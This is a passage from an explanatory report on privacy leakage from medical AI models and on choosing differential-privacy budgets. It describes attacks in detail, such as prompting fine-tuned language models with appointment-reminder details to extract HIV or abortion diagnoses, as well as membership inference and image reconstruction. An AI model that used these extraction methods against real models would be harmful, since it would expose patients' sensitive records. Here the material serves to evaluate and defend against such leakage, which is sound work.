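A year earlier, Tonekaboni's team had tested EHRMamba2, another model trained on MIMIC-IV. An outsider could copy their tests, which are black-box, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs. The tests vary how much the attacker knows about the patient. Given basic demographic details, the model predicted sensitive infectious diseases, such as HIV and hepatitis, with an AUROC of 0.55. Given the first 50 codes of the patient's record, the AUROC rose to 0.74. It rose from 0.62 to 0.75 for substance abuse and from 0.60 to 0.72 for mental illness.

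Either memorisation or sound medical inference could produce this pattern, and Tonekaboni and colleagues reported no held-out comparison for this test. Instead, they examined individual cases in which the model predicted a sensitive condition in more than 30% of its continuations. In one, it reasonably predicted HIV for a patient whose record included a very low count of a type of immune cell. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from little more than a history of falls. They flagged the second prediction as suspicious, but heavy drinking often causes falls, so the model may be generalising there too.

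To help decide such cases, they changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If a small change in age makes the prediction collapse, the model has probably tied it to one person. In their two main examples, the prediction held up at similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. They also tried membership inference on 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data and found no significant difference between the two groups. The records they reconstructed most closely were short and full of routine blood tests with mostly normal results, which would be of little use to an attacker.

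### Models trained on clinical notes

The first evidence on clinical text came in 2021, when Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on hospital notes and then tried to extract patients' names and conditions from it. Their simple probes recovered nothing meaningful, but the researchers warned that more advanced attacks might. Studies of larger models, which write text instead of filling in blanks, have since found much more leakage.

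Li, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned two models of 8 billion parameters to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System (*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, 2025; published in Nature Communications in June 2026). They gave the models the start of each training record and counted how often the output matched at least 30 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) of the rest. Llama 3's output matched for 2.3% of records when given the first 50 tokens and for 28% when given the first 500. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 0% and 7%.

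Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned Llama reproduced 3,192 identifying details that the team could confirm in the original records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. In 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the originals, reviewers found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of addiction and facts about relatives.

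These counts show that a fine-tuned model can output real patients' details, but they probably overstate how much it memorised. Li and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier version, not with held-out patients. Fine-tuning on one hospital's notes also teaches a model that hospital's stock phrases, its doctors' names and the usual range of dates, which would all help it match a record it had never seen. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), which used German hospital records among other data, reports that fine-tuning sometimes reduced the extraction of dates and postcodes below the original model's level, while names remained at risk. The original model had not seen the records, so the dates it "extracted" were guesses.

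*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) did include patients from outside the training data, and its results are the most worrying. The team further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 small family practices in the United States. The notes still contained names and dates. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, the team compared 200 training patients with 200 outsiders of similar age, sex and number of notes. About half of these patients had the diagnosis.

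An attacker who knew only public facts, such as age, gender and occupation, learned nothing from the model. The average AUROC was 0.53, no higher for training patients than for outsiders. Adding the patient's name and part of their medication list raised it to 0.59, again with almost no difference between the groups. Leakage was much greater when the attacker knew the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice location, details that appear on a typical appointment reminder and that a relative or billing clerk could easily know. The average AUROC was then 0.74, about 0.22 higher than for outsiders, and it reached 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion.

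With these prompts, 96% of the generated notes copied at least one 30-token passage from the patient's own records, often combining text from several visits. But copying isn't always disclosure, because 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the copied passages also appeared in other patients' notes.

The AUROC figures are also limited because they cover only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis, which was roughly a third of outputs for HIV and abortion. When the model attributed HIV to a patient after an appointment-style prompt, it was right every time, but nearly half of the test patients had HIV, compared with 1% of the training patients. Among ordinary patients, where HIV is much rarer, even a low rate of false alarms would make many such claims wrong. The team had also chosen only training patients with at least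 one of the six diagnoses. Ronaghi and colleagues accept that using identifiable notes may overstate the risk for hospitals that remove names first, but point out that removal is imperfect.

None of these studies establishes why Qwen leaked so much more than the Imperial model. Names and dates may be part of the reason, since they let an attacker single out one patient. Qwen's size relative to its training data may also have contributed. It had nine parameters for every token of clinical text, while the Imperial model had about one for every six tokens.

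### What makes leakage worse

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise heavily, and Imperial's overfitted model is an extreme example. Weak leakage from a model trained on 228,508 patients therefore gives a clinic little reason to expect the same from a model trained on 1,000.

Repetition also affects how much a model leaks. Doctors often copy text from an old note into a new one, and in the family-practice data, 37.5% of the copied passages that were both revealing and unique to a patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Deleting exact duplicates doesn't solve this. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that an altered copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one, and that this effect depends mainly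 on shared wording, not shared meaning. The effect should therefore be greater for lightly edited clinical notes than for intelligence reports that describe the same informant in different words.

Copying increases with longer training, even while the model is still improving on new patients. Li's team saved one of their models after every pass through the data. Copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass. Diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh pass, when the copying rate was 7.5%. By the tenth, accuracy had fallen and copying had reached 11.6%. Stopping at the peak avoids some of the leakage, but most of it has happened by then. Larger models also copied more in the team's tests. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) reports similar effects of dataset size, model size and overtraining in models that generate medical images.

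### Failed attacks and exposed patients

A successful attack proves a model leaks at least as much as the attack recovered, but a failed attack sets no upper limit on leakage. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* cites work from 2022 which found that the standard membership attack substantially underestimates leakage. An auditor of the family-practice model who had stopped after trying names and medication lists would have reported almost no leakage, even though the model can disclose an abortion to someone holding an appointment reminder. An audit that finds leakage is therefore a good reason to add noise, but one that finds none is a much weaker reason to leave it out.

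An attack's average accuracy can also hide leaks about a few patients. Suppose an attack identifies one training patient in 1,000 with certainty and does no better than a coin toss on everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 50.05%, which looks like guessing, but in a dataset as large as Imperial's it would expose about 229 people.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, found this pattern in real data. As in their ECG study, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, this time for each of seven medical datasets. They then compared the models' confidence in each record when it was in the training data and when it wasn't. Average attack success was close to guessing, but every dataset contained a few highly vulnerable patients. In a collection of skin images, no patient had an attack AUROC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model. About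 one patient in 1,000 did with a much larger model, and one in 10 did when that larger model used sharper images.

The most exposed patients were often unusual. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the full dataset, even though the models were trained only to predict breast density. In emergency-department records, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most vulnerable as in the full dataset.

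Because these are membership attacks, the attacker must already have the record to run them at full strength. But some emergency patients remained vulnerable even when the attacker knew little more than their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attack can also require few resources. Using one publicly available model for comparison, the team attacked two public chest X-ray models and reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the members and non-members came from different hospitals, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

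Imperial's canary scores are more informative than an average alone, because they would reveal a group of patients whose labels the model predicted with confidence. But each patient had only one random label in one model, so nobody can tell whether the model memorised the one training patient who scored above 0.5 or the score was due to chance. Finding out requires training many models with and without the same person. Knolle and colleagues could do this because most of their models were small and most of their images were only 64 pixels wide, and they still estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on a single high-end processor. For a language model with billions of parameters, the same approach would cost far more than most hospitals could pay.

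## Translating a budget into an attacker's chance of success

A hospital that lacks the resources to train hundreds of trial models can still calculate, from ε alone, the most any attacker could learn about a patient from the finished model. This maximum depends heavily on what the attacker already knows, and much of the disagreement over how strict a budget should be is about how much prior knowledge to assume.

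### What an attacker can come to believe

Suppose an HIV clinic releases a model trained on its patients' records. An insurer holds a customer's medical record from another source and suspects that she attended the clinic. Before looking at the model, it puts the probability at p. After examining the model, it should multiply its odds by a ratio, namely the probability that training would produce this model with her record in the data, divided by the probability without it. Under pure DP, where δ is zero, that ratio is at most e^ε. Odds of p to 1 − p can therefore rise to at most e^ε·p to 1 − p. As a probability, this is

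e^ε·p / (1 − p + e^ε·p)

| Privacy budget | Belief starts at 50% | Belief starts at 1% | Belief starts at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | at most 73% | at most 2.7% | at most 0.03% |
| ε = 3 | at most 95% | at most 17% | at most 0.2% |
| ε = 8 | at most 99.97% | at most 97% | at most 23% |

At ε = 1, an undecided insurer remains unsure, and one with a vague suspicion learns little more. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows even the vague suspicion to become near-certainty. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the same formula and extends it to attacks on many people at once.

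Private training normally has a δ above zero, so a rare unlucky run can reveal more than the formula allows. For an attacker who starts at 50%, *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest possible rate of correct guesses, averaged over all possible runs, as (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1). A δ of 10⁻⁵ raises that rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

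### Searching for members

Now suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients in a town of 100,000, and an attacker who holds everyone's records wants a list of the clinic's patients. For each person, the attacker decides which possible models would count as evidence that the person is a patient. Call that set of models S. The chance that training produces a model in S when the person's record is in the data is the true-positive rate, and the chance when it isn't is the false-positive rate. The definition of DP then becomes

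true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

If the attacker accepts one false alarm per 1,000 non-patients, the list will contain about 99 people who never attended the clinic. Ignoring δ, it can contain at most 2.7 real patients on average at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 3. At ε = 8, the formula gives a maximum of 2,981, which sets no limit because the clinic has only 1,000 patients.

This limit has no effect once the false-positive rate reaches about e^−ε, which is 37% at ε = 1, 5% at ε = 3 and 0.034% (one in 2,981) at ε = 8. DP also holds with the two datasets swapped, so the attacker must still miss a few members, but at ε = 8 this guarantees only that the attacker misses about one patient in 3,000.

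### Why these are ceilings

These figures are upper limits for an attacker who knows every other record, sees the model after every training step and makes perfect use of both. A real attacker will usually do much worse, and a model with ε = 8 may leak nothing useful, as in Noor's experiments with planted phone numbers. But Kulynych and colleagues cite earlier tests in which attackers with all these advantages came close to the limits calculated with modern privacy accounting.

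The figures above are also higher than they need to be, because they are based on one pair of ε and δ rather than the shape of the noise. For a single release protected by Gaussian noise, with δ at 10⁻⁵, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right can reach at most 55% at ε = 1, 64% at ε = 3 and 80% at ε = 8. In the town, the attacker at ε = 8 would find about 77 of the 1,000 patients, along with the 99 false alarms. Most patients would stay off the attacker's list, but 44% of the people on it would be patients of an HIV clinic, compared with 1% of the town.

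Converting the budget for a full training run, with its many steps and random batches, requires a numerical calculation, and Kulynych and colleagues have released software for it. They applied their method to the state-level figures of the 2020 US Census, which have an ε of 10.6. Under the standard conversion, an attacker's chance of correctly inferring a personal attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points, but their method shows that it could rise by at most 52. Anyone judging a moderate budget should ask for a figure calculated this way, since ε alone makes such budgets look worse than they are.

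The starting belief p has to include whatever the attacker could learn from the other patients' records. If the attacker could use a model trained without the customer's record to infer a 30% chance of HIV from her list of medicines, then p is 30%, and DP limits only the rise above that. The formula also assumes either that the attacker knows all the other records or that people's records are independent. Swanberg and colleagues warn that the standard guarantee no longer holds when records are not independent, as when a daughter's notes describe her mother's cancer.

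### From confirming a record to recovering one

A budget that guarantees almost nothing about membership can still give strong protection against reconstruction, because the attacker must choose among many possibilities instead of two. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) proved that under pure DP an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record is at most e^ε times the chance of the best blind guess. If the target is a random nine-digit number, a blind guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, and at ε = 8 the attacker's chance is at most about three in a million.

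A given ε protects a record better when the attacker has more of its detail to work out. Balle and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows almost nothing about a record made up of d numbers, such as the pixels of a scan, is extremely unlikely to succeed as long as ε is small compared with d. Conversely, they proved that a training method must satisfy DP if it prevents exact reconstruction even by attackers who have narrowed the record down to two candidates. The two attacks differ only in how many candidates remain, so there is no sharp line between them.

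Their own attack assumes the attacker knows every training image but one. The attacker trains many copies of the model, each with a different substitute for the missing image, and then trains a second network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's weights. This recovered recognisable pictures from small image classifiers trained without DP, but it failed against models trained with DP, even with very large budgets.

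A stronger attack made reconstruction possible at a lower budget. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, let the attacker see the noisy gradient from every step. This attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 on small colour photographs. The difference fits the theory, because the photographs contain more detail.

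Hayes and colleagues also calculated a ceiling on the attacker's success rate directly from the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. They gave the attacker ten candidate images, one of which was in the training data, so a blind guess would succeed 10% of the time. With ε fixed at 4, the ceiling was about 20% when batches averaged 1% of the data and about 35% when they held nearly all of it. Their attack succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, so these ceilings are close to what an attacker can achieve. The belief formula gives a ceiling of 86% in both cases. The same ε can therefore offer quite different protection against reconstruction, depending on how the hospital trains the model.

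How easy the secret is to guess matters even more. Swanberg and colleagues asked what budget would keep a model from helping an attacker close more than 5% of the gap between their starting chance of guessing a secret and certainty. An ε of 17.8 was enough for a random nine-digit number, but the most guessable name in a set of company emails needed 2.37, and the most common nine-digit password needed 0.25. A diagnosis is often easy to guess, like the common password. If an attacker starts with a 50–50 guess about a yes-or-no diagnosis, the belief formula gives an ε of about 0.1 for the same limit.

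Images are at the other extreme, and the newest bound gives some formal support for using moderate and slightly loose budgets with them. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) combines a limit on how much information training can reveal about an image with an estimate of how varied such images are. The attacker again knows every other record and sees every step. On photographs of celebrities' faces at ε = 16, this attacker's typical error is at least 51% of the error from the best guess made without the model. At ε = 8, this minimum is between 68% and 75% across four image collections.

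None of those collections is medical. A reconstructed image with half the error of a blind guess may still reveal a lot. The bound is also an average over all images, and Bourne and Allison point out that an attacker may reconstruct particular records more accurately.

### The case for a strict budget

For some datasets, such as the records of an HIV clinic or a psychiatric hospital, a person's inclusion is itself secret. Balle and colleagues note that it can show that the person was tested or treated for a condition. A budget chosen only to prevent reconstruction would give no meaningful guarantee that a person's inclusion stays secret.

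In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could tell whether that person had contributed to a mixture of many people's DNA, even in trace amounts. The same reasoning applies to a disease study that publishes only average genetic frequencies, because each participant slightly shifts hundreds of thousands of averages. The attacker already has the person's DNA and learns, without reconstructing any data, that the person was in the group with the disease.

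The clinic also has reason to choose a strict budget because it can't withdraw the model once it is released. A strict guarantee already accounts for the possibility that attack methods will improve, or that someone who now knows only a former patient's age will later get her full record from a data breach.

Privacy loss also adds up across releases. If the clinic retrains its model every year for five years, with ε = 1 each time and mostly the same patients, simple addition gives a total of ε = 5. An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion that a patient is in the data could then reach at most 60% confidence, compared with 2.7% after one release. Starting with a small budget leaves the clinic some room for later releases, whereas using ε = 8 on the first model leaves almost no membership guarantee.

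### The case against: three medical imaging datasets

The best-developed medical argument against strict budgets comes from Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*. They argue that the attacker assumed in the DP proofs is unlikely ever to exist in medicine, because hospitals guard their data closely and someone who already had the training images would have little reason to attack the model. They think membership inference by an attacker who already holds the target's record matters very little in practice, and they expect patients to worry much more about someone recovering their scans.

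They therefore measured reconstruction risk under three threat models:

- **Worst case:** The attacker controls the model and its training settings and has access to the dataset, so the only task is to match what the model reveals to the right image. The risk is a mathematical upper limit.
- **Relaxed:** The attacker doesn't know the target image beforehand but has an algorithm that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and must decide whether the result is a real training image. This is also an upper limit.
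- **Realistic:** The attacker has no access to the data and has to use an existing attack. The risk is the share of images that this attack recovered.

In the realistic attack scenario, hospitals train a model together under a malicious central server. The server adds layers to the front of the network so that the gradient contains a copy of the input image, and sets the batch size to one so that images don't overlap. An image counted as reconstructed if it scored above 80% on a standard measure of structural similarity.

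The researchers used three datasets. RadImageNet is a large collection of radiology images for classification. HAM10000 contains 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which they sorted into those that need immediate treatment and those that don't. MSD Liver contains scans in which the model has to outline the liver and any tumours. The performance score for the first two is the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. For the liver scans, it is the Dice score, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps with the correct one.

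| Dataset | ε | Performance | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13.18% | 3.96% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 1 | 15.6% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 8 | 37.5% | 1.22% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22.30% | 0.78% | 0% |
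| | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MSD Liver | 1 | liver 42.8%, tumour 1.0% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0% |
| | 8 | liver 74.7%, tumour 3.0% | 17.96% | 3.68% | 0% |
| | 20 | liver 79.1%, tumour 5.6% | 74.24% | 27.37% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | liver 91.2%, tumour 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | liver 91.6%, tumour 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The performance figures are a strong argument against requiring ε = 1 everywhere. At that budget, the RadImageNet model kept 90% of the ordinary model's score, but the skin-image model was not far above chance and the liver-scan model found almost no tumours. A strong privacy guarantee does little for a patient whose tumour is missed. However, these results come from difficult tasks and modest models. The team trained every model from scratch, and even without DP the tumour score was only 28%.

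For the liver scans, the worst-case limit on an attacker's chance of success rises from 1.66% at ε = 1 to 17.96% at ε = 8 and 74.24% at ε = 20. The limits are much lower for the larger datasets at the same ε. This is consistent with an attacker having to pick the right image out of the whole dataset, since a blind guess is more likely to succeed when there are fewer images.

The realistic attack recovered every image without DP and none at any budget in the table. At ε = 10⁹, scores on the skin and liver datasets were statistically indistinguishable from those of models trained without DP. However, the team did only five training runs per setting and could have missed a small drop. The protection failed at ε = 10¹⁵, where the attack recovered 39% of the liver scans with an error of 10% or less.

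Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train AI models on sensitive data without DP, because even a tiny amount of noise stopped an attack that otherwise made nearly perfect copies of patients' scans, with little or no loss of accuracy. This supports a minimum level of protection, but it doesn't show that ε = 10⁹ is enough. They warn readers not to treat the results as permission to use any budget, and they recommend a very high budget only as an alternative to no privacy protection.

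The argument for that minimum is convincing when several hospitals train together and one party could tamper with the process. It is weaker for a hospital that trains alone and releases only the final model. When the server could not reduce the batch size from 3,328 to one, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images even without DP, and someone who sees only the final weights has less information than the server. Small amounts of noise may still be worth adding in that case, but they would only reduce a risk that is already less than total.

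### What a very loose budget gives up

At ε = 10⁹, the factor e^ε has more than 434 million digits, so DP puts no useful limit on membership inference. The imaging study didn't include any membership attacks, so its results don't measure how much protection remains in practice. Some protection may remain, as in Knolle's ECG experiments at ε = 1,000, but that budget is a million times smaller.

The same noise can prevent an attacker from reconstructing a record but still let them infer membership. Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024) calculated both risks in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, for a record of 1,000 numbers and a noise multiplier of 1. After one training step, an attacker with ten candidate records could pick the right one up to 38.9% of the time. An attacker with no candidates would get a reconstruction whose expected correlation with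 the original was at most 3.2%. After ten steps, these limits were 97% and 10%. Having candidates helps because the attacker can combine weak evidence from all 1,000 numbers to pick one record, instead of having to recover each noisy number separately.

The result therefore depends on the attacker knowing almost nothing about what the images look like. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (Schwethelm, Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) tests an attacker who does have this knowledge. The team passed the noisy images from the attack in the bounds paper through a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise, and recovered far more than the original attack had.

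With heavy noise, the generator produced plausible pictures unrelated to the originals. With less noise, the results shared features such as gender or hair colour with the real person, and with less still, they became close copies. An attacker without the original could work out which features were real by generating several versions and seeing what they had in common. Even a generator trained on everyday photographs produced reasonable reconstructions of chest X-rays when there was little noise. Schwethelm and colleagues' results show that a simple addition, a kind of model anyone can download, can make a failed attack succeed. They don't show at what budget the liver scans would become vulnerable, because the team didn't test the attack used on those scans and reported a signal-to-noise measure instead of ε.

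The zero in the "realistic" column also depends on what counts as success. A reconstruction with 70% similarity would not count, even though it might show a tumour or the outline of a face. Balle and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the smallest leak that would seriously harm the person, so choosing it involves policy as well as image quality.

### How realistic is the worst-case attacker?

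The argument for strict budgets also rests on a questionable assumption, that the attacker already holds every record in the training set except one. Few outsiders will ever have that much of a hospital's data. If the noise needed to stop such an attacker makes a cancer model useless, the hospital loses the model's benefits to guard against someone who may not exist.

Some ordinary situations come close to the worst case, however. A hospital might add 50 of its own patients to a public research collection. Or it might update its model every week, so that anyone comparing two versions knows only a handful of new patients can account for the difference. In joint training, each partner knows its own records and can choose what to contribute. Kulynych and colleagues note that the worst-case model covers attackers who plant data. An employee, or a foreign intelligence service that has stolen the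 files, may have access to almost all the data.

A damaging attack does not always require the other records, either. The attacker who extracted abortions and HIV diagnoses from the family-practice model needed only the information on an appointment reminder. Ziller's team are right that an attacker who already has a scan gains little by confirming that it is in a dataset of one hospital's patients. The attacker gains much more if the record came from somewhere else and the dataset is a list of people with one disease. The team's own liver data may be an example, since people whose scans are used to train a tumour detector will often have had a suspected or confirmed tumour.

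### What later work adds

Later work by Kulynych and colleagues supports part of Ziller's argument. They cite the imaging study as evidence that budgets above 10 can stop practical reconstruction attacks, and their bounds support the view that the usual conversions exaggerate the risk. The bounds also let an analyst choose what the attacker is assumed to know at the start. An attacker trying to infer a patient's HIV status might know only how common HIV is in the population, while another might know the patient's demographics, and the risk from the same model would differ between the two.

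This flexibility is useful but open to abuse. An organisation that wants a loose budget can assume an attacker who knows very little and then report a very small risk. Kulynych and colleagues warn about this and suggest that, for high-risk cases such as a public model release, it may be better to use the worst figure over all the attacker's possible starting beliefs. Swanberg and colleagues also caution against using their bounds as a general excuse to weaken protection.

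Better calculation may also reduce the pressure to loosen the budget. One of Kulynych's tests used a model that judges whether a film review is positive, and limited the rise in an attacker's chance of success to 15 percentage points. An older method of calculating that risk required enough noise to reduce accuracy to 52%. With the newer method, less noise met the same limit, and accuracy rose to 70%. A hospital should try the newer method before it gives up on a guarantee.

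### Which assumption fits which release

The worst-case assumption fits a model whose weights will be public and whose training data comes from people with a stigmatised condition, such as an HIV clinic's patients. Membership in the dataset is sensitive, the attacker has unlimited time, and the clinic can't control what else the attacker knows. The assumption also fits genetic data, because a DNA profile lets an attacker test for the same person in any number of datasets, and files on informants, whose inclusion is secret.

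Short, guessable facts need nearly as much care, even when revealing membership is harmless. It may be common knowledge that a patient uses a particular family practice, but an attacker may want to know whether she has had an abortion. That question has only two possible answers, so the reassuring results about high-dimensional images don't apply. Clinical notes contain many facts like this, and the large budgets in the imaging study don't show what budget would protect them.

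The reconstruction assumption fits a general hospital's X-rays much better. Learning that someone's X-ray is in the training data reveals only that they once had an X-ray there, and the main concern is that the image itself might leak. A moderate budget can be reasonable if the hospital calculates the reconstruction risk from its actual training settings and counts all of a patient's images together. Ziller's team could not count images by patient for RadImageNet, because some patients contributed several images and nobody had recorded which, so the protection for those patients may be weaker than the table suggests. The assumption also fits a company's trade secrets when their existence is public and only their content matters, as Ganesh and colleagues argue.

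The "realistic" attacker fits a narrower case, in which known hospitals train a model together, their images stay on site, and the main threat is that the server could reconstruct the images. In that case, a very loose budget is much better than none and reduces accuracy only slightly. It would be a poor basis for publishing the finished model, because attacks that nobody has tried yet would then matter too.

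The hardest cases are small datasets about people with a sensitive condition. These datasets most need the strict guarantee, but in Ziller's study the strict budget harmed model performance most on the smaller datasets. Ziller's team says a hospital with such data may have to accept more risk or find more data. A hospital whose data come from an HIV clinic can also decide not to release the model.

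## Measuring and reducing the loss of accuracy

Small datasets lose the most accuracy under a strict budget because the noise stays the same size however few patients there are to outweigh it. In each step of DP-SGD, the software adds noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum of the clipped gradients, then divides by the batch size, B. For a model with d parameters, the noise that remains is a list of d random numbers with a total length of about

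σC√d / B

The useful part of the step is the average of the clipped gradients. Its length is at most C, because no clipped gradient is longer than that.

Suppose σ and C are both 1, the model has a million parameters, and each batch contains 5% of the patients. A hospital with 2,000 patients has about 100 in a batch, so the noise has a length of about 10, at least ten times the length of the signal. A group of hospitals with 200,000 patients has about 10,000 in a batch, which reduces the noise length to 0.1. Both get the same ε if they train for the same number of steps and use the same δ.

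Comparing the lengths of the noise and the signal overstates the small hospital's difficulty. Almost all of the noise points in directions unrelated to the signal, and over many steps it partly cancels out while the signal accumulates. A model can therefore learn from steps that are mostly noise, but it needs more steps, and each one uses up some of the privacy budget.

The small hospital can't solve this just by using larger batches. When the noise is heavy, ε is roughly proportional to (B/N) × √T / σ, where N is the number of patients and T the number of steps. Rearranging this gives

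σ/B ∝ √T / (ε × N)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The batch size no longer appears on the right, so for a given number of steps the noise in the average depends only on ε and the number of patients. Halving the number of patients does as much harm as halving ε. *TAN Without a Burn* (2022), a study of how DP-SGD behaves at different scales, gives a similar rule of thumb: once σ is above about 2, ε depends only on the total amount of noise in the training run.

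Protecting whole patients can shrink a dataset too. When Knolle and colleagues kept one ECG per person, one training set fell from 475,512 recordings to 146,332 and the other from 6,147,511 to 1,767,104. By the rule above, reductions of this size more than triple the noise in each average at the same ε and length of training.

### What medical studies have found

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) collected accuracy figures for many kinds of medical data in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, the journal version of their review of 74 studies. They conclude that models usually remain clinically useful at an ε of about 10, especially for imaging, but often lose a lot of accuracy when ε is near 1. The losses are greater with small or varied datasets.

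| Data | Measure | Without DP | Smaller ε | Larger ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular records | AUROC | 98% | 70% (ε = 1) | 92% (ε = 10) |
| Skin images (dermoscopy) | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61.2% (ε = 10) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) | 95.3% (ε = 7.5) |
| Brain MRI | Accuracy | 90.1% | 81.6% (ε = 1) | 90% (ε = 10) |
| Chest X-rays | Accuracy | 92.9% | 84.7% (ε = 1) | 91.5% (ε = 10) |
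| CT scans, detecting contrast dye | Accuracy | 99.5% | not reported | 97.4% (ε = 8) |

Each row comes from a different study, so the table is a poor guide to which kind of data suits DP best. The studies used different models, measures and amounts of data, and the review's accuracy table doesn't give the privacy unit. The tabular study used two other ways of adding randomness instead of DP-SGD. For one set of liver scans, the review lists an AUROC without DP and a Dice score with it, so the two scores can't show how much accuracy was lost.

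A small drop in accuracy can also mean a large proportional rise in errors. The CT model was wrong 0.5% of the time without DP and 2.6% of the time at ε = 8, or about five times as often. A model that performs poorly without DP has little accuracy to lose. In one study in the review, the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, was 19.6% without DP and 19.8% at ε = 1. A model for microscope slides scored 81% at ε = 2.9 and only 78% at ε = 10, which suggests that chance or training choices can outweigh the effect of the budget.

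The figure for skin images may already be out of date. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports accuracy within 5% of the non-private model at ε = 1 on DermaMNIST, a set of small skin images. However, about 67% of those images show ordinary moles, so a model that labeled every image an ordinary mole would be right that often. A private model could therefore keep most of its overall accuracy while missing many of the rarer conditions, including melanoma.

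In *Impact of differential privacy on breast ultrasound image classification performance*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of accuracy on a typical small dataset of 2,149 images. They used 1,504 of the images to train only the last layer of a model pretrained on everyday photographs. Accuracy at telling benign from malignant images fell from 94.9% without DP to 89.5% at ε = 10 and 77.4% at ε = 1, with δ set to 10⁻⁵. Labeling every image benign would have given an accuracy of 60%.

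Yang and colleagues recommend ε = 1 or more with δ = 0.1, because the larger δ improves accuracy. A hospital should not follow this advice, because that δ is about 150 times 1/n, where n is the number of training images, so the extra accuracy comes from giving up the privacy guarantee.

### Survival analysis

Much medical research tries to identify which factors affect patients' outcomes, and a privacy budget that preserves a model's predictions may not preserve what it shows about those factors. *Benchmarking the Utility of Privacy-Preserving Cox Regression Under Data-Driven Clipping Bounds* (Fukuyama, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied the Cox model, the standard method for estimating how factors such as age or tumour size affect the time until death or relapse. The study used five clinical datasets with 168 to 6,524 patients and ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

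The main tests used local DP, which adds noise to each patient's data before anyone analyses it. At ε = 1, about 90% of the statistically significant factors lost their significance, even in the largest dataset. In many settings, the model's accuracy in predicting which of two patients would die or relapse first was close to chance.

Adding more patients helped little at that budget because local noise doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The method also has to divide ε among all the factors. With seven factors and a total ε of 1, each gets one-seventh, and the typical noise added to a patient's age is seven times the range of ages in the dataset. The software then moves any value outside that range to the nearest end.

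Larger budgets gave better but uneven results. At ε = 10, 81% of significant findings were lost in the dataset of 168 patients, 40% in one with 2,982 patients, and 69% in the largest. When the team added noise only to the factors and left survival times intact, predictions came close to their original accuracy at an ε between 5 and 30. Keeping at least half of the significant findings required an ε between 10 and 60. The team puts the practical minimum at roughly 10 to 30.

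False findings were also common at these larger budgets. In the largest dataset, one factor that was not significant in the original analysis became significant in almost every simulation at ε = 100.

These results may be too optimistic. The team set the noise using the smallest and largest values in the real data as limits, which reveals something about the patients, so their method has no formal DP guarantee. A version with a guarantee would need to add more noise or use part of its privacy budget to set those limits.

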